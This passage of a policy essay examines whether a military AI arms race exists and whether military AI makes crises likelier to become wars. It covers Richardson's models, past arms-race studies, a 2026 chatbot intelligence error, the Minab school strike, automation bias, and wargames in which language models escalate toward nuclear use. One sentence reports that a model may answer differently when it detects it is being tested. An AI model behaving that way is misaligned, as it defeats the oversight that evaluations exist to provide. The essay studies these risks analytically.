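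Official texts show that both governments think in terms of competition, but they are less clear about its cause. The Department of War memorandum of January 2026 refers to an "AI arms race" and says that "speed wins". It mentions adversaries repeatedly but never names China. It attributes the race to the pace of commercial innovation in America's private sector, which would belong in Richardson's g (motives independent of the rival's arms) rather than his k (the reaction to those arms). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), written for the US National Defense University, puts more weight on the rival, arguing that plans for "intelligentized warfare" abroad press American forces to move faster.

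Xi said in 2024 that technology would be the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition, while China's embassy in Washington calls for "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Chinese defence scholars are franker. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* finds that they see AI as a unique chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, and that many worry the PLA is still behind. Each military therefore has people warning that the other is ahead, which can keep a race going even if only one side's warnings are right.

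The clearest case of action and reaction is between Russia and Ukraine. Each side jams the other's drones, and each has responded by letting drones find targets without a pilot. Scharre suggests that this kind of competition resembles what biologists call an arms race, in which foxes and rabbits keep getting faster and neither gains on the other. That looser meaning seems to fit military AI better than Wallace's.

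### Chips that companies would have bought anyway

The most visible part of the supposed race is the construction of data centres, and defence ministries have little to do with it. CEPA notes that profit drives AI development and that the leading companies don't make weapons. GenAI.mil probably needs no more than about 1,400 chips, or 0.007% of the roughly 20 million in use worldwide. If every defence ministry stopped buying AI, companies would still build data centres to sell chatbots and coding agents.

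Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, rejects the term "arms race". He told The New York Times that AI is changing armed forces much as electricity and computers did, and nobody describes the spread of electricity as an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* makes the same comparison and adds that counting private investment would weaken the case for an arms race, since most of it isn't for weapons.

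Commercial chips can still intensify a military rivalry if the other side counts them as military capacity. A Chinese planner who expects Washington to take over civilian data centres in a war has reason to respond to Amazon's chips as well as the Pentagon's. In Richardson's terms, y would then include computing that the American government never ordered and might never use. This would strengthen the case that an arms race has begun, but the Pentagon would have caused only a small part of it. Ferguson (2026) does use the label in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, but he bases his argument on AI's power to change the balance of military strength rather than on what ministries are spending.

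### Does calling it a race make it one?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the word "race" itself does harm. If American officials invest because they believe in a race, China sees hostile intent and invests too, and each round of spending then seems to prove the officials right. A University of Chicago thesis, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), similarly argues that the race framing shapes budgets, military planning and industrial policy.

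American politicians use the idea of a race to oppose regulation. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than adopt European-style rules. It is harder to show that talk of a race changed anyone's mind, because companies and politicians who already disliked regulation had every reason to use it. Hegseth's memorandum is better evidence, because the race is his stated reason for taking a specific risk. He tells officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably an AI system does what people intend).

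Rushed testing has killed American troops before, even without a rival close behind. The Pentagon was behind schedule on the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, and faced a deadline that came from the budget, so it carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre worries that fear of China would add to schedule pressure, and that AI is harder to test than an aircraft.

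Arbel and Tokson also think racing defeats its own purpose, because discoveries in AI spread, so a country that speeds up also speeds up its competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Just knowing that the approach worked helped others to follow, and DeepSeek released a rival four months later.

### Did past arms races lead to war?

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which sells AI weapons, expects them to prevent wars between great powers by making the likely losses too great. Researchers have tested whether armaments cause or prevent war mostly by counting how many international disputes turned into wars.

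| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Paul Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Susan Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace's result was so strong partly because he divided the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries. Diehl used a different measure of arms races and found a difference in escalation small enough to be due to chance. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined the competing measures and sets of disputes and still found a link, though a weaker one. On these figures, a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war after an arms race, but nearly three-quarters of disputes that follow an arms race do not become wars.

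States that expect to fight have good reason to arm first, so a military build-up before a war didn't necessarily cause it. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) examined 161 countries over 75 years and found no increase in conflict soon after military spending rose. A 12% rise in spending was associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. The likelihood fell by 3.6% in democracies but rose by 0.8% in autocracies. Higher spending was also associated with deadlier wars.

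These findings conflict with Sample's less than they appear to. Benmelech and Monteiro studied any increase in spending, and most of their conflicts were civil wars, whereas Sample studied rapid build-ups by both sides of an existing dispute, which is much closer to the situation between the United States and China over Taiwan. None of this research covers a build-up made up largely of software.

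### Does counting a rival's chips calm a race or feed it?

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped to create Maven, thinks secrecy is dangerous. He told The New York Times that armies might field unsafe systems "because we each feel like the other side is hiding something". In the assurance game, showing a rival that its fears are exaggerated is enough to stop both sides arming. But visible weapons have also contributed to arms races. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two combined, so it had reason to build more battleships when it saw other countries building them.

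Richardson's equations suggest that overestimating a rival's arms can turn a limited build-up into an unlimited one. If k is 0.5 but each side believes the other has three times the arms it really has, each behaves as if k were 1.5, and the build-up never stops. If each overestimates by less than a factor of two, the build-up still levels off.

A rival's military computing power is unusually easy to overestimate because armies can take over civilian chips. Suppose China's army kept to a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents while the whole country had two million. An American planner who trusted the boundary between military and civilian computing would see restraint, but one who assumed the worst would plan against 200 times as much computing power. A national chip count shows what a country could do but gives almost no evidence of restraint, so by itself it is more likely to increase a rival's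 fear than to reduce it. A count of separate military data centres, together with notice before an army takes over civilian ones, would give better evidence.

Governments have become less willing to accept arms limits of any kind. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. It lapsed even though warheads and missiles are far easier to count than military uses of AI, and the two countries had decades of practice at inspecting them. The expiry is stronger evidence about relations between Washington and Moscow than about China, which never joined. But American planners expect to face two major nuclear rivals by 2030, and a limit that looks adequate against one may look too low against both. Negotiators would have the same difficulty setting a ceiling on military compute.

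## Do military AI systems make a crisis more likely to become a war?

Even a modest build-up can make war more likely if the new weapons make a crisis harder to control. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or escalating. Military AI could weaken it if leaders have less time to correct a mistake, officers trust a wrong output, or opposing systems react to each other in ways that escalate the crisis. Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles could threaten a country's ability to retaliate, and cheap uncrewed weapons could lead governments to expect smaller losses from starting a fight. Events in 2026 provide some evidence about mistakes and misplaced trust. Evidence about the other risks comes mostly from experiments, older crises and arithmetic.

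### A nuclear cargo that did not exist

In September 2026 CNN reported that the American military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war".

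*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a partisan newsletter, gives further details from CNN's account. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts, and the analyst then used AI again to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials intervened. The write-up may have done as much damage as the original error, because officers tend to assume that somebody has checked a report in that format.

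US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, and CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying. The story relies on anonymous sources, and the claim that war was close is one source's opinion. Intelligence agencies made similar mistakes before AI. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but the dispute never came close to war. The 2026 incident happened during the war with Iran, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An armed boarding could also have gone wrong more easily than an agreed inspection.

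### Less time to catch a mistake

Officials could correct the report partly because ships are slow, but AI-assisted targeting leaves less time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the Iran war, 20 people in an American army corps used the Maven platform to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a figure of 5,000 targets in one day. If ten people were reviewing targets at any given time over 24 hours, with one person per target, each target would get less than three minutes, or about 14 minutes if there were 1,000 targets.

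In a crisis, a commander who expects an attack within minutes may feel unable to wait for a second opinion, even if the first report is wrong.

But faster analysis can give leaders more time. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If software cut the time analysts needed to assess a warning from 15 minutes to 5, a president would have 10 more minutes to decide. The effect depends on whether armed forces use the time they save to think or to act sooner. In the war with Iran, the American military seems to have used much of the time it saved to strike more targets.

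### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) notes that the US military had not officially accepted responsibility by September. An investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not published the findings by late October.

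AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Its report relied on officials involved in the unpublished review, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), another partisan newsletter. The officials also blamed outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. If the images were out of date, software working as intended could still have recommended the school. In the opinion of the retired general David Petraeus, a human made the final decision, but a human can approve a bad recommendation.

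The targeting error at Minab killed many children, but it did not turn a crisis into a war because the war had already begun. In a smaller clash, a similar mistake could make it politically impossible for a government to back down. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

### Do officers trust AI too much?

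Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is right. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet that the system had misidentified as missiles. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's computer had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

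Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and AI knowledge.

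By the study's count, cadets also rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which would give about 524 easy rounds with advice. The study analysed 516, so it seems to include trials in which cadets kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

The results suggest that training may help, although the cadets differed from the public in other ways and took part for very little course credit. Nobody knows whether they would do as well when tired and under fire, or when reading a fluent intelligence report instead of a simple identification. Earlier research found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. As military AI improves, officers may therefore become less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

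### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the experiment that first drew wide attention to this subject, though it is now mostly of historical interest. They had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases with nuclear weapons, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and the simulated players hardly responded to one another in discussion.

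In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games reaching the level of battlefield nuclear use | Games reaching the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
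|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 95% of games. Because Payne ranked a threat of strategic strikes above actual battlefield use, that figure may include games in which neither side fired a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Threats mostly failed, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

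GPT-5.2 reached the level of battlefield use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with one of these replacements.

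In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got a different result. They let AI players describe their own moves and set their own aims in a border dispute. The players avoided war, even after one side gained extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying whether it chooses from a menu and whether it has a set goal. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest another cause of escalation, which is that models learn from published texts on nuclear strategy that contain far more about threats than about backing down.

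The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

That result conflicts less with Payne's than it seems. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47). The design of the games or the way each side reacted to the other could explain the rest of the gap.

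The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of escalation questions. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which could partly reflect real differences in strategy. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that a model may also answer differently if it detects that it is being tested.

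### What a model playing a president can show

These games show what particular models write in particular situations. Panda and Reddie argue that the games reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. A real president can wait a day, ask for more information, and hear objections from advisers. The president also has a family and a country to lose, and gives orders through officers who may question them. A model in Payne's games made its decision alone, for an imaginary country, in a contest that one side had to win.

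The results are more relevant to AI as an adviser than as a decision-maker. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but staff may still ask a model to draft the options. Jensen and colleagues worry that models that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. A model that gives different advice each time could also let officers keep asking until they get the answer they want.

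The most useful experiment would give similar teams of officials the same crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without. Existing games with human players had other aims. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that varied what experienced players knew about how much AI a rival used. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés played against an AI-run Russia. That game tested whether software could be a believable opponent.

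### When automated systems react to each other

Two systems that each work as intended can still behave dangerously together. Suppose each side's system answers whatever it detects with a response 10% stronger. The 50th response would be about 117 times as strong as the first action (1.1^50). If each response took one second, reaching that point would take 50 seconds. If a person took an hour to approve each response, it would take about two days, which would give the two sides time to talk.

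Something similar has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9%, and they recovered most of the loss within the hour. The fall stopped after a futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, but no institution can pause the armies of two rival states in this way.

Payne's games suggest that escalation depends partly on which models face each other. In a crisis over an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against a copy of itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. This is only one game per pairing, but a government that tested its system only against a copy of itself could easily miss a danger that appears against other systems.

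Sceptics can point out that commanders have little reason to let software choose how far to escalate. Most automated defences shoot down incoming missiles rather than attack the country that fired them. There is no public record of two military AI systems driving a real crisis towards war, so this danger remains mostly theoretical.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear powers deter attack partly by hiding some of their weapons. A day after its pursuers lose it, a submarine travelling at 5 knots can be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England. AI could narrow the search by combining faint signals from underwater microphones, satellites and drones. It could also search satellite images for the trucks that carry mobile missiles.

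A first strike would have to destroy nearly all of these weapons. Suppose a country has 50 mobile missiles, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one. The table shows the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile, using the earlier formula and again ignoring losses the attacker would suffer either way.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Chance that none survives | Smallest worthwhile prize, as a multiple of the damage from retaliation |
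|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 12 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.65 |

A small improvement in tracking missiles could make a large difference to deterrence, and neither side could be sure how well the tracking worked. Even a mistaken fear could be dangerous, because a government that thought its missiles were exposed might send them out of their bases early in a crisis, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire at the first warning.

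The defender can respond with decoys, jamming, quieter submarines or more missiles. The attacker would also have to find all the missiles at about the same time and have weapons close enough to hit them before they moved. There is no public evidence that any country can do this to a major nuclear power. The danger is greater for a country with few missiles, such as North Korea.

### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

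Uncrewed weapons could make it easier to start a fight, because a leader who would not risk 20 pilots might risk 1,000 drones. But a government that loses a drone may also be less likely to retaliate, because it has no deaths to avenge.

Using uncrewed aircraft may make an attack more likely but retaliation less likely. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft nearby. President Trump approved airstrikes in response, then cancelled them, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. Iran might not have fired if the only target had been a crewed aircraft, and the United States might have retaliated if the shootdown had killed anyone.

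Wargames that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with national security professionals also found that players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This restraint applies only to the loss of the drone. If a cheap drone hits a barracks, the country under attack will respond to the deaths of its soldiers, regardless of what the drone cost.

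### Better warning and fewer mistaken identifications

The strongest argument that AI could calm a crisis concerns false alarms. In 1983 Soviet computers wrongly showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more.

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis, officers might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, and the same alarm would seem 91% likely to be real.

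AI that compared several sensors might cut false alarms to one day in 10,000. Officers in the crisis would then be 99% sure of any alarm, and might be less willing to doubt it as Petrov did. Even if they became twice as likely to act on a false alarm, the tenfold fall in false alarms would still cut the danger by a factor of five. The harder problem is proving the new rate, because a false alarm would occur only about once in 27 years. The system would also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to learn from.

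AI that identifies aircraft, ships and buildings is easier to test, because armies can check its answers against known examples. It could have prevented the Vincennes tragedy if the crew had trusted it. A second system that looked for recent signs of civilians before each strike might also catch errors like the one in Minab, if it used newer images than the first system.

### Would a compute limit reduce these dangers?

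A compute limit would do little to prevent mistaken analysis or misplaced trust, because the analysis takes little compute. If the chatbot that misread the ship's cargo had 70 billion parameters and processed 20,000 tokens, its answer took one H100 about seven seconds. With the same model, reading 100,000 tokens about each of 5,000 targets a day would take about two H100s, or perhaps 20 at more realistic efficiency. A limit low enough to prevent such analysis would shut down an army's office chatbots first.

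Testing and rules on use would help more. An army could label AI-written intelligence, require a second analyst to check the original sources, and set a minimum time for reviewing each target. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has instead sped up its adoption of AI. In May 2026 it increased the number of AI suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to test models. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable AI but assigned no office to ensure it and provided no money for the work.

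The search for mobile missiles depends more on the amount of compute. Suppose an attacker divided China's 9.6 million square kilometres into satellite images 500 metres across. The small detector from the earlier drone example could check all 38 million images in ten minutes on about five H100s. A language model with 70 billion active parameters, using 1,000 tokens per image, would need more than 22,000 H100s to do the same. With a limit of 10,000 chips, the language model could complete the search only once every 22 minutes. In that time, a truck at 40 kilometres an hour could travel about 15 kilometres.

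A ceiling on military chips would protect the missiles only if the small detector missed things that the larger model found. No country is known to photograph all of China every ten minutes, so a limit on satellites or antisubmarine sensors might protect the ability to retaliate more directly. The ceiling would also restrict the analysis of warning data, which can run on the same machines, and negotiators would have to decide whether to exempt that analysis.
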